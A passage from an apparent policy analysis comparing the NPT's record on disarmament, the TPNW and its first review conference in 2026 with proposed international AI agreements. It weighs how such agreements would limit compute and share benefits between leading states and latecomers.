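The consensus rule is another problem for the argument. Stronger disarmament language would have pleased the disappointed majority but lost the agreement of the five nuclear-weapon states. Russia and the United States could accept the final text because it required so little of them. Russia called it "a serious compromise" and regretted that Viet had not put it forward, and the United States said it would have joined a consensus on it.

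Chatham House offers the 1985 review conference as a contrast. Nuclear arsenals were then close to their peak, and Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier, yet the conference agreed on a final declaration because the United States and the Soviet Union co-operated. A poor disarmament record therefore does not by itself prevent agreement. The two superpowers also had a reason to be accommodating that their successors lack, because the treaty was due for renewal in 1995 and the other parties would have a vote.

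The lack of disarmament explains why the recent drafts were weak and why few governments fought for them, but quarrels involving the nuclear-weapon states better explain why the drafts failed. Chatham House thinks another dispute might have blocked the 2026 text if the one involving Iran had not. South Korea and Japan were unhappy that all mention of North Korea's weapons had been removed, apparently at Russia's insistence, and European governments resented the loss of a paragraph on Zaporizhzhia. Many delegations voiced concerns about the text in their closing remarks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026). But complaining about a text afterwards is much easier than blocking it, and most of these governments would probably have let it through.

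### What a failed conference means

Viet warned before the conference that the treaty might lose its credibility if there was another failure, and afterwards he called the result "disastrous for this regime". The American delegate asked whether the review process was still relevant. Elbahtimy calls the argument that the treaty can do without outcome documents "self-soothing". In his view, a treaty's strength comes from its political authority and its members' willingness to keep investing in it, and three failures show that the members no longer agree even on what the treaty is about.

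Others point out that the treaty is binding even without an outcome document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that the parties' legal commitments remain, although she also urged the parties to take the three failures "very seriously". Inspections continue, and non-nuclear-weapon states are still bound not to build nuclear weapons. NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) finds both views partly right. It compares the reviews to the annual UN climate conferences, which often end in weak or contested texts but keep governments talking and reporting to one another.

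The treaty's history partly supports the calmer view. The treaty survived the failed conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005, and the parties made it permanent in 1995, only five years after the second failure. North Korea announced its final withdrawal in 2003, three years after perhaps the most successful conference of all. Since the five nuclear-weapon states have carried out so few of the commitments they accepted in 2000 and 2010, the lack of a new document may not change their behaviour much. This record is reassuring about the treaty's survival, but it also means that even successful reviews have been a weak way to enforce Article VI.

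Those earlier failures were isolated, however, and the next conference usually succeeded. The parties last agreed on disarmament measures in 2010 and will not hold another review until 2031, so they will go at least 21 years without agreeing on new ones. For states that hoped to hold the five nuclear-weapon states to their existing promises, no document may even have been better than the final draft. Sethi and Samudra note that the draft only recalled the 2000 undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals, and qualified it with the words "in accordance with Article VI". Because the parties did not adopt the draft, the 2000 wording still stands.

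## How non-nuclear states responded: withheld cooperation and the ban treaty

Nearly all the governments that think the five nuclear-weapon states have neglected Article VI have stayed in the NPT, since leaving would usually hurt them more than it would hurt the five. Instead, they have attacked the treaty as unjust, and some have refused stricter inspections or limits on making nuclear fuel. More than a hundred of them also negotiated a second treaty, the TPNW, which bans nuclear weapons.

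### The charge of nuclear apartheid

India, which never joined the NPT, tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, then the Indian prime minister's senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs, defended the tests to American readers in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), a title that refers to the treaty's division of states into two classes.

Singh mostly accuses the five permanent members of the Security Council of inconsistency. If nuclear weapons make them safer, he asks, why would the same weapons make India dangerous? He adds that dozens of countries across Europe, the Americas and the Pacific are protected by another country's nuclear weapons, and that only Africa and southern Asia have no such protection. He calls these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". India would accept disarmament by everyone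 or equal security for everyone. He also blames the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995, which in his view made the five arsenals permanently legitimate. Before that, he writes, India could have accepted having the ability to build weapons without openly deploying them.

Prime Minister Vajpayee had given a different reason at the time. A critic, in an article archived by the South Asia Citizens Wire, pointed out that Vajpayee's letter to President Clinton on the day of the first tests alluded only to the threat from China and Pakistan, and not to the unequal nuclear order. Singh also dwells on these two neighbours in his essay, and India had first tested a device in 1974, two decades before the extension he complains of. Unfairness therefore probably did more to justify the Indian bomb than to cause it. India had also given up nothing under the NPT, so it could object that the treaty was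 unequal but could not claim to have been cheated.

South Africa had standing to criticise the nuclear-weapon states because it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. At the close of the failed 2015 review conference, its ambassador, Abdul Minty, called the division between nuclear haves and have-nots "nuclear apartheid", as This Is Africa (2015) reports, and likened the treaty to minority rule. Minty had spent decades in exile campaigning against apartheid. About a week earlier, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *NPT conference enters final week with nuclear powers hardening their stance*, he had answered the nuclear-weapon states in a 27-minute speech and warned that the conference would achieve nothing unless they became more flexible.

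In *How We Can Overcome Nuclear Apartheid*, the disarmament campaigner Richard Lennane prefers a comparison to Martin Luther King's description of America's founding documents as a promissory note on which the country had defaulted. This suits Article VI better than the apartheid comparison does, because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states acknowledge the promise and dispute only what it requires and when.

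South Africa repeated its complaint in 2022. Its *South African National Statement to Main Committee II* calls non-proliferation the most successful part of the treaty, but objects that the five kept asking others to do more of it "without Nuclear Weapon States delivering on their end of the bargain". Its *South African National Statement for Main Committee I* describes Article VI as the only article that had seen no progress in 50 years. That is an exaggeration, given how far the American and Russian arsenals have shrunk. After the conference broke down, the South African government's *International Relations and Cooperation on conclusion of the 10th Review Conference* (2022) blamed all five for refusing tangible progress on disarmament, although only Russia had rejected the final text.

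The Non-Aligned Movement has put the complaint into plans and legal positions. In a working paper for the 2010 review conference, it proposed eliminating nuclear weapons in three phases, the last beginning in 2020. The nuclear-weapon states accepted no such timetable. In its papers, the movement also treats any inspections beyond what a state's safeguards agreement legally requires as voluntary. Because some 120 governments have to agree on these papers, they are a better guide to what all members can accept than to how strongly any one member feels.

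### Refusing stricter inspections

The Additional Protocol is the most important voluntary measure. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT party, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. Ordinary safeguards concentrated on declared material and were poorly suited to finding anything else. In 1997 the IAEA therefore approved the Protocol as a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. States that adopt it must report on activities such as uranium mining, fuel research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, in some cases within two hours, and can take environmental samples that may reveal undeclared work.

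More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force, though the NPT does not require it. Western governments have pressed for the protocol to become the standard, and some of the states that refuse cite Article VI.

Brazil has most openly tied its cooperation to disarmament. Its 2008 national defence strategy stated that it would accept no additions to its NPT obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil kept this position after President Barack Obama committed the United States, in a 2009 speech in Prague, to seek a world without nuclear weapons. *Brazilian Responses to the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review* (2011) found that Brazilian officials and experts welcomed Obama's new nuclear policy with some scepticism. The government still insisted that it would not sign the Additional Protocol until the five nuclear-weapon states went much further,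 though it did not specify how far.

Brazil has other reasons to refuse. It enriches uranium with centrifuges whose design it wants to protect, and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. It also says it already accepts more scrutiny than most countries, because Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency since the early 1990s. A government that would rather not sign anyway can justify its refusal with a condition as vague as "much deeper" disarmament.

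Egypt's refusal has more to do with Israel. Egyptian governments have long argued that they should not take on further duties while a nuclear-armed neighbour remains outside the NPT. They have stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for similar reasons. American and Russian disarmament would not resolve this objection, though Egypt can fairly say that the promise of a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, made to secure the treaty's 1995 extension, has not been kept either.

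States also disagreed over who should be allowed to make nuclear fuel. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and reprocessing spent fuel yields plutonium, which can be used in bombs too. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that supplier countries stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. This would have added a permanent division in civilian technology to the existing one between states with and without nuclear weapons. Other proposals would have put fuel-making under international ownership or guaranteed supplies to countries that went without it. Many non-aligned states resisted all of these proposals. They cited Article IV, which protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, but the record on disarmament under Article VI also gave them a reason to distrust any new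 bargain.

A commentary from the European Leadership Network, a London-based group of former officials and analysts, goes further and describes non-aligned members as determined to block all progress on non-proliferation, including verification, export controls, shared fuel production and collective responses to rule-breaking. It attributes this to the treaty's unequal terms and one-sided implementation.

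Some governments that complain about disarmament have still accepted an Additional Protocol. South Africa brought one into force in 2002, and Indonesia, which led the campaign against indefinite extension in 1995, did so in 1999. Mexico has one too. When the IAEA's board voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, 27 members voted in favour, including Brazil and Egypt. Three voted against, and five abstained, including South Africa and Indonesia. Governments that make the same complaints thus behave differently when asked to help. Their own fuel programmes and their neighbours seem to predict their behaviour at least as well as their speeches about disarmament do.

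### Evidence for a link

Researchers have tried to establish whether disarmament affects other states' support for non-proliferation. Deepti Choubey put this question to foreign ministry officials from sixteen non-nuclear-weapon states in interviews for the Carnegie Endowment's *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?* (2008). The states included American allies inside and outside NATO, leading countries of the global south and members of the Non-Aligned Movement.

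American officials hoped at the time to trade steps such as ratifying the test-ban treaty for other countries' acceptance of tighter non-proliferation rules. The officials Choubey interviewed thought this unfair, because the five nuclear-weapon states had already promised such steps and were now asking for something more in return. They wanted the old commitments fulfilled before they would consider new obligations. Carnegie's *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?* (2008), a summary of a public discussion of the report, adds that the Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar asked for the thirteen steps of 2000 and American ratification of the test ban. A French diplomat objected to the word "bargain", since disarmament was in the nuclear-weapon states' own interest.

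Interviews like these are good evidence of how officials understand a deal, especially since allies shared the complaint. The interviews are weaker evidence of what governments would do if the five nuclear-weapon states kept their disarmament promise. Officials who expect to be asked for concessions have reason to demand a lot in return, and blaming Article VI is less embarrassing than admitting a commercial motive. Choubey also notes that the foreign ministries she spoke to often disagree with their own defence ministries, especially in NATO countries.

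Obama's first term was a rough test. His administration recommitted itself to eventual abolition, signed New START and reduced the declared role of nuclear weapons, all close to what Choubey had recommended. The 2010 review conference then agreed on an action plan, which the 2005 conference had failed to do. But the plan only encouraged states to adopt the Additional Protocol, and Brazil did not adopt it. The improvement was more in tone and agreement than in new duties. The test was incomplete, though, because the Senate never ratified the test-ban treaty, which was near the top of most lists of disarmament steps.

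Christopher Ford, the former American official who defended a narrow reading of Article VI, took the period as proof that the link did not exist. He had long doubted what he calls the "credibility thesis". In the New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, he observes that proliferation problems had on the whole worsened over two decades while the superpowers' arsenals plummeted.

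Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, listed every argument he could find on either side of the question, sorted them into five groups (security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology), and compared them. He distinguished a direct link, where a nuclear-weapon state's behaviour prompts another country to seek the bomb, from an indirect one, where resentment makes other countries less willing to enforce the rules against somebody else.

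Knopf argues, roughly, that there is probably some link between disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states and nonproliferation, and that it varies with the circumstances, because every argument for or against a link has exceptions. For example, critics say that disarmament by the five is irrelevant because states seek nuclear weapons in response to regional rivals, but sometimes the rival is one of the five, as China is for India. In his summary, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, he gives most weight to fairness. Psychological research shows that people react strongly when they think someone has broken a bargain with them, even when doing so harms them. A government might therefore refuse to help enforce the NPT even though it does not want its neighbours to have nuclear weapons.

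This method can show that a link is plausible and how it would work, but not how strong it is, and evidence about resentful individuals may not apply to foreign ministries. Knopf himself expects the benefit of disarmament to be modest. He also considers the opposite worry, that cuts would frighten American allies into building their own weapons. In his research on security guarantees, he found that allies care less about the size of the arsenal than about consultation, defence co-operation and the overall relationship.

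In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) tested whether the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was statistically related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states supplied non-nuclear countries with sensitive nuclear technology, and how governments voted on non-proliferation in the Security Council. He found no evidence of a relationship with any of these, and the result held when he measured the arsenal differently or used only part of the data. In his view, security, economic and political conditions explain nearly all of this behavior, and American policy explains little.

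This is the best evidence against a direct link, and it deserves more weight than diplomats' assurances. It is less informative about an indirect link. The American arsenal has only one size in any year, so the comparison rests on 67 annual figures, however many countries the data cover. Those figures rose until the 1960s and then mostly fell, while many other things also changed. The five permanent members cast a third of the votes in the Security Council, and most non-aligned states rarely sit there. Kroenig's main outcomes do not include adoption of the Additional Protocol, which is where countries such as Brazil say they are withholding cooperation.

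Knopf also argues that warhead numbers are the wrong thing to measure. Non-nuclear states, he writes, care more about whether the five intend to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, which they judge from decisions such as whether to ratify the test ban. A country that scraps thousands of surplus warheads while designing missiles to last until the 2070s has not shown them that it intends to disarm. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to disprove, because there is no agreed way to measure intentions.

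Even some hawks have accepted that disarmament can indirectly help non-proliferation. A bipartisan commission that advised the US Congress in 2009, whose members included former defence secretary James Schlesinger, doubted that American cuts would influence North Korea or Iran. But it warned that other nations might not support non-proliferation efforts if the nuclear-weapon states took no further agreed steps to rely less on their arsenals (Reif 2013).

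The studies suggest that the broken or delayed promise has hurt the five nuclear-weapon states, though much less than their critics predicted. It has probably not caused any country to build a bomb, but it has made it harder to add rules that the treaty's drafters did not think of in 1968. This kind of harm could be greater in AI, where a limit on training compute would have to fall as algorithms improve, and incumbents might need the latecomers' consent again every few years.

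### From the humanitarian conferences to a vote

States that wanted to do more than withhold cooperation needed a forum in which the five nuclear-weapon states had no veto. They built on the 2010 review conference, whose final document expressed deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway invited governments to Oslo in March 2013 to examine those consequences, and 127 attended. Mexico held a second conference at Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria held a third in Vienna that December, with 158 states. Experts described what a detonation would do to hospitals, food supplies and the climate, and concluded that no state or aid agency could cope with the casualties. All five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the first two conferences, but the United States and the United Kingdom attended the third.

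The subject drew in governments that would never have signed a non-aligned working paper. In April 2013 Minty told an NPT preparatory meeting, on behalf of a large group of states, that nobody should use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances" (SAnews, *NPT states strengthen stance against use of nuclear weapons*, 2013). The South African government's *Joint statement delivered by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty* lists Denmark and Iceland, both NATO members, among the supporters. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, refused to sign, which Minty called "extremely regrettable" in the Hiroshima newspaper Chugoku Shimbun (Tanaka, *Interview with Abdul Samad Minty, South African ambassador*). Japan did endorse a reworded statement that October.

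Austria pledged in Vienna to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than a hundred governments later endorsed the pledge. International law already banned biological and chemical weapons outright but had no equivalent ban on nuclear ones. After the 2015 review conference failed, supporters of a ban took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. In December 2016 the assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban.

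No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, so the negotiators wrote a prohibition that did not need those states' help instead of a longer, complete disarmament treaty with rules for counting and dismantling warheads. They adopted the TPNW on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

### Terms for an armed state

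The TPNW prohibits its parties from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Parties also may not host another country's nuclear weapons or help anyone do what the treaty forbids.

A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can destroy its weapons first and then let inspectors verify that they are gone. Or it can join while still armed, but must then take the weapons off operational status immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan with fixed dates for destroying them irreversibly. The treaty left the final deadline for destruction to the first meeting of its parties, held in Vienna in June 2022, which set it at ten years with a possible extension of up to five.

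| Subject | NPT | TPNW |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have nuclear weapons | Five states that tested before 1967 | No party |
| Duty of an armed party | Pursue negotiations in good faith | Stand the weapons down and destroy them |
| Deadline for disarming | None | Ten years, extendable by up to five |
| Inspection of disarmament | None | By an authority that the parties designate |
| Another state's weapons on a party's soil | Allowed, according to the United States and its allies | Removal within 90 days |
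| Notice needed to leave | Three months | Twelve months |

Non-nuclear states thus set the disarmament deadline that Article VI lacks. But the deadline starts to run only when a nuclear-armed state joins the ban treaty, and none has. The treaty also doesn't make rivals any more able to trust one another to disarm. Several armed states could agree to join together, and supporters expect something like this, but those states would first have to resolve most of the issues they have so far failed to resolve.

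### The first review conference

The ban treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it. By December 2026 it had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the states outside it: all nine nuclear-armed states and the countries under American nuclear protection, including NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Even supporters have been slow to ratify, and the number of states that have done so is less than two-thirds of the number that voted for the text in 2017.

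The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, under the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo. *TPNW First Review Conference* (2026), by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), says the meeting was held to examine how the treaty was advancing its goals. ICAN won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for helping to bring the treaty about. Forty-six countries came as observers, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

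The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The main practical result is a programme to help people harmed by nuclear explosions, including the more than 2,000 tests since 1945. The UN will manage the programme, which matches affected communities with governments and organisations offering help. The parties put off creating an international trust fund, so the programme depends for now on voluntary contributions.

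The declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026) and calls on every state outside the ban treaty to join. It also warns that artificial intelligence in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the risk of nuclear use, and asks nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. Seven months earlier, Russia had objected to a passage on the same subject at the NPT's review conference.

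The contrast between the two conferences is too favorable to the TPNW. Its parties can agree on strong language about nuclear weapons because none of them has any, whereas an NPT review needs the consent of states that do.

### Objections and replies

In October 2018 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that they would not support, sign or ratify the TPNW. They argued that it ignores the security conditions that lead states to keep nuclear weapons, and that it would not eliminate any of those weapons. The United States, Britain and France believe that deterrence has helped to prevent a major war in Europe and north-east Asia since 1945.

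Supporters of the ban treaty reply that even one failure of deterrence would also harm states without nuclear weapons. Both sides are partly guessing, because nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without the bomb. The prediction about warheads has been right so far. Supporters answer that they never expected the armed states to sign quickly, and that they want to make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones. But most states with chemical weapons had come to see little military use in them before giving them up, and the five nuclear-weapon states don't see nuclear weapons that way.

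The five also say that the TPNW contradicts the NPT and risks undermining it by giving governments a rival forum. The TPNW's preamble describes the NPT as the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation, and supporters present the ban as one of the "effective measures" that Article VI requires every party to negotiate. Little evidence supports the charge of undermining. No state has left the NPT for the TPNW, and the three failed NPT reviews since 2015 broke down over other disputes. The charge is also awkward coming from the five, because their own conduct under Article VI is the reason the TPNW exists.

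The criticism of the TPNW's inspection rules is more serious. The treaty requires parties without nuclear weapons to keep the safeguards they had when it took effect for them, and to accept at least the standard ones. It does not require the Additional Protocol, and so missed a chance to make stricter inspections universal. Supporters point out that a state already applying the protocol must keep applying it. Many non-aligned governments treat the protocol as voluntary, so fewer states would probably have joined under a firmer rule. The treaty also gives little detail on how inspectors would verify the destruction of an arsenal, and leaves most of that to an authority that does not yet exist.

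Finally, the five deny that the treaty can bind them in any way. A treaty binds only its parties, though its ban can in time become customary law that applies to all states. A state that has objected consistently from the start can generally claim exemption from such law, and the five began objecting before the text was finished.

### Effects on arsenals, alliances and investment

No nuclear-armed state has removed a warhead because of the TPNW, and China, France and Britain have moved towards larger arsenals since its adoption.

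Alliance policy has, if anything, moved the other way. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided against signing it in 2019 and joined NATO in 2024. Belarus, which had backed Minty's statement in 2013, has said since 2023 that it hosts Russian nuclear weapons. Germany and Norway sent observers to the parties' first two meetings but not to the third, in March 2025. Japanese politicians are debating whether to relax the country's rule against letting nuclear weapons onto its territory, according to *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026), a newsletter by Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner for the ban. The war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection explain these shifts far better than the treaty does, but the treaty has not prevented them.

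A few allies of nuclear powers have joined the ban treaty, including the Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan, which has one with Russia. Neither was hosting nuclear weapons or helping to plan their use when it joined, so membership required no visible change in either alliance.

The ban treaty's effect on investment has been mixed. In January 2018 the Dutch civil service pension fund ABP, one of the largest in Europe, said it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, and campaigners credited the treaty. But Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded such companies more than a decade earlier, so the treaty reinforced an existing trend. Selling shares also does little to a manufacturer whose customer is a government. The companies building the new American missile, submarine and bomber depend on public contracts, and rising costs have so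 far brought them more money.

ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, claimed a different kind of influence at the end of the 2026 conference. In the preceding days, Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its compensation law for test victims. Parke said both governments knew the conference would take up the subject. The timing suggests she may be right, but veterans and survivors had campaigned in both countries for decades. Compensating people for past explosions is also a much smaller concession for a nuclear power than giving up its weapons.

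## What AI proposals ask for now and promise for later

Researchers have published several outlines of an AI agreement, and in each one some states accept limits while others offer something in return. Non-nuclear states wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons almost fifty years after the NPT, but latecomers to AI could still ask for a deadline before they give anything up.

None of the five outlines discussed here comes from a government, and only one has a full set of draft articles. An essay that doesn't mention a deadline may still be compatible with one. But in their 1967 drafts, the United States and the Soviet Union left disarmament for other states to raise, and those states got only one weak sentence on it.

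In the outlines, incumbents may promise that they will later restrain themselves, share the benefits of AI, or lift the limits on latecomers. In the NPT, Article VI is a promise of restraint and Article IV is a promise to share. The treaty never offered to lift its ban on new nuclear-weapon states, so its record is least informative about promises to lift limits on AI.

### Who accepts limits first

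The AI proposal closest to the NPT is a model called "NPT+", which Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. A few great powers would keep developing advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and compensate the states they shut out. Emery-Xu and co-authors think it is too early to choose between NPT+, inspections that cover everyone, and a single international monopoly, but they expect NPT+ to be the easiest to set up. Such a regime can work without the consent of the states it restricts, as American controls on chip exports already do. An excluded state might therefore have less to bargain with than Mexico or Sweden had in 1968, when the superpowers wanted their signatures.

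*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety rules. The proposal is modelled on Article III of the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to states without safeguards. The agreement would need only a few participants, because the key companies in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country that lost access would feel the effects quickly, since chips go out of date within a few years at most and nobody can usefully stockpile them. Belfield also discusses chips that would slow down or stop unless their digital certificate was regularly renewed, which would let suppliers enforce the rules after a sale.

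*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of countries with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting both efforts. The main tool against non-members would be export controls on chips and cloud computing. Members that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off their access to frontier hardware and software.

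The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no privileged group of developers. Under its first article, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". No party may allow a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must also move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities.

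Countries that stay out of this agreement would fare much worse than those that stayed out of the NPT. Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and non-parties "are denied such access". Sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties would be refused by default. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off that access. India stayed outside the NPT and built a bomb. Under this draft, a country that tried something similar with AI would face sanctions, and possibly action to disrupt its programme.

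Waslekar's *India's AI Gambit* makes a proposal from the latecomers' perspective. It urges India to rally the Global South behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement", which it calls an "inverse" NPT. Waslekar heads the Strategic Foresight Group, an international think tank, and does not speak for the Indian government. The agreement would cap training at 10<sup>28</sup> operations and separately limit the computation used to run models. Waslekar says the training cap is 100,000 times what India's current language models use and would therefore restrain only the few companies seeking "unchecked dominance".

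By those figures, India's models took around 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Indian company training a model of that size would need permission from US and Chinese inspectors. Each proposal applies one ceiling to everyone, but Waslekar's is 10,000 times higher, so latecomers would give up almost nothing by accepting it.

### Promises of restraint

NPT+ has no counterpart to Article VI. The great powers would agree on norms of use, and perhaps on limits like those in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, but they would not commit to giving up advanced AI or even to negotiating about doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention help with nuclear energy, but not disarmament, when they describe what states without nuclear weapons received under the NPT.

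They expect so little because they find no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They do not count the ban on biological weapons, because its main parties had nuclear weapons instead and thought biological ones added little. If they are right, a promise of restraint from the leading AI states would probably be empty, and leaving it out is more honest. But latecomers would then be accepting a lower rank permanently. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that under NPT+ "there is probably no way to avoid a stratified international system".

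Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement include a more modest restraint that starts early. Governments would regulate their own frontier developers, which might have to notify a regulator before a large training run, submit to safety tests, and eventually get approval in advance. These duties fall mainly on incumbents, since hardly anyone else trains such models. They are meant to make frontier AI safer but would not stop it from advancing. Belfield expects the largest training runs to reach about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030 if trends continue, 10,000 times the figure for GPT-4, and suggests that the United States and its allies could carry them out in a joint project.

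It is also unclear who would hold the incumbents to these duties. Under Chips for Peace, member states would write international standards into their own law, and an international body and other members would check on them. O'Keefe worries that governments may go easy on their national champions, and that they will be even less willing to regulate AI they develop themselves. Expulsion, a serious threat to a country that imports its chips, is a weaker one to the United States, where Nvidia designs them. America's allies have some leverage, because a Taiwanese company makes about 90% of advanced AI chips and a Dutch one is the only supplier of the machines needed to print them. But these countries depend on the United States for their defence, and it is hard to imagine them cutting off its supply over a lax safety inspection.

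Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of deferred restraint by proposing a limit that would bind the leading countries from the start. Their ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations was already below what the leading models used in training when they wrote. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times that amount. The United States and China would have to stop such training when everyone else did, and each would use its own inspectors and intelligence services to watch the other. If one cheated, the other could resume. This resembles the American-Soviet missile treaties more than the NPT, and latecomers would benefit from enforcement that the two rivals would carry out for their own sake.

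Latecomers would have little protection if the two rivals agreed with each other. The two countries initially make up the whole Executive Council, which governs the agreement. They appoint the head of its technical body and can recall that person. The technical body can authorise exceptions for activities its head considers safe, including training runs above the ceiling, unless a council member vetoes them. Washington and Beijing could therefore approve larger runs for themselves. Other countries may join the council's debates if invited, but they have no vote to stop this. Coe and Vaynman's account of the NPT, in which two superpowers colluded to police everyone else, suggests that such cooperation between rivals could happen in practice.

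A different version of the draft gives other countries a larger say. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, all parties meet at least once a year with one vote each. A 15-member council has ten elected members and reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. Exceptions to the training limits need a two-thirds majority, so those five could not grant themselves one without support from at least five elected members.

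The United States and China might refuse to join this fairer arrangement. Scher and colleagues defend their two-member council partly because they think decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities, and partly because fewer vetoes make an agreement easier to adjust. They allow for more members later. The NPT's negotiators faced a similar choice in 1968 and also chose terms that the two most powerful states would accept.

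Waslekar's proposal also binds incumbents from the first day, but its cap of 10<sup>28</sup> operations may not constrain them for some time. If Belfield's projection is right, the cap would affect the largest developers before 2030. Better algorithms would loosen it by allowing more capable models to be trained with the same number of operations. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a model trained at the cap after five years would match one that needs about 2.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations with today's methods (10<sup>28</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup>). After ten years, the figure would be about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup>. Waslekar wants the cap reviewed every five years, and the reviewers would have to lower it sharply to keep it as strict as it was at the start.

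The cap would initially last ten years, the only fixed term in any of the five outlines. In 1995 the NPT's fixed term gave the non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage, but this cap would limit the strongest developers. If it lapsed unless governments renewed it, the United States and China could demand concessions for an extension or let it end.

### Promises to share

Benefit sharing can mean very different things. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish three forms:

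- sharing the resources that developers need, such as computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods;
- sharing access to finished systems, through applications, paid connections to a company's model, or models that anyone can download;
- sharing money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them.

When a benefit is promised for later, it matters a great deal whether the giver can take it back. A country keeps the chips it has received, the engineers it has trained, the money it has banked and the model weights it has downloaded, but the giver can withdraw cloud computing credits, a connection to a model running in another country, or a share of profits that nobody has earned yet. Dennis and colleagues consider it an advantage of cloud computing that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed, but a government whose tax office or hospitals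 depend on that access may disagree.

They acknowledge that frontier AI states could renege, and that a recipient that had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable and dependent than if it had never been offered them. They conclude that sharing schemes will probably need "commitment and accountability mechanisms". Powerful states could also push recipients into policies against their own interests by threatening to withdraw the benefits.

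Incumbents have the opposite fear. O'Keefe warns that recipients might break the agreement and keep the shared computing power and model weights, so sharing has to be "robust to their defection". Latecomers are safest with benefits they can keep whatever happens, but incumbents are safest giving benefits they can switch off. Money paid in advance probably comes closest to suiting both. The giver cannot take it back, and it provides no dangerous capability by itself, although a government could spend it on chips.

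Most of the proposals lean towards benefits that the giver can withdraw. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people in excluded countries could use advanced AI remotely, without obtaining the model itself. They think the regime cannot survive without compensating states that bear its economic cost, because those states would otherwise protest and try to weaken the limits. They also warn that great powers may lose interest in providing the incentives that keep other states compliant, a warning that fits the NPT's history after 1995.

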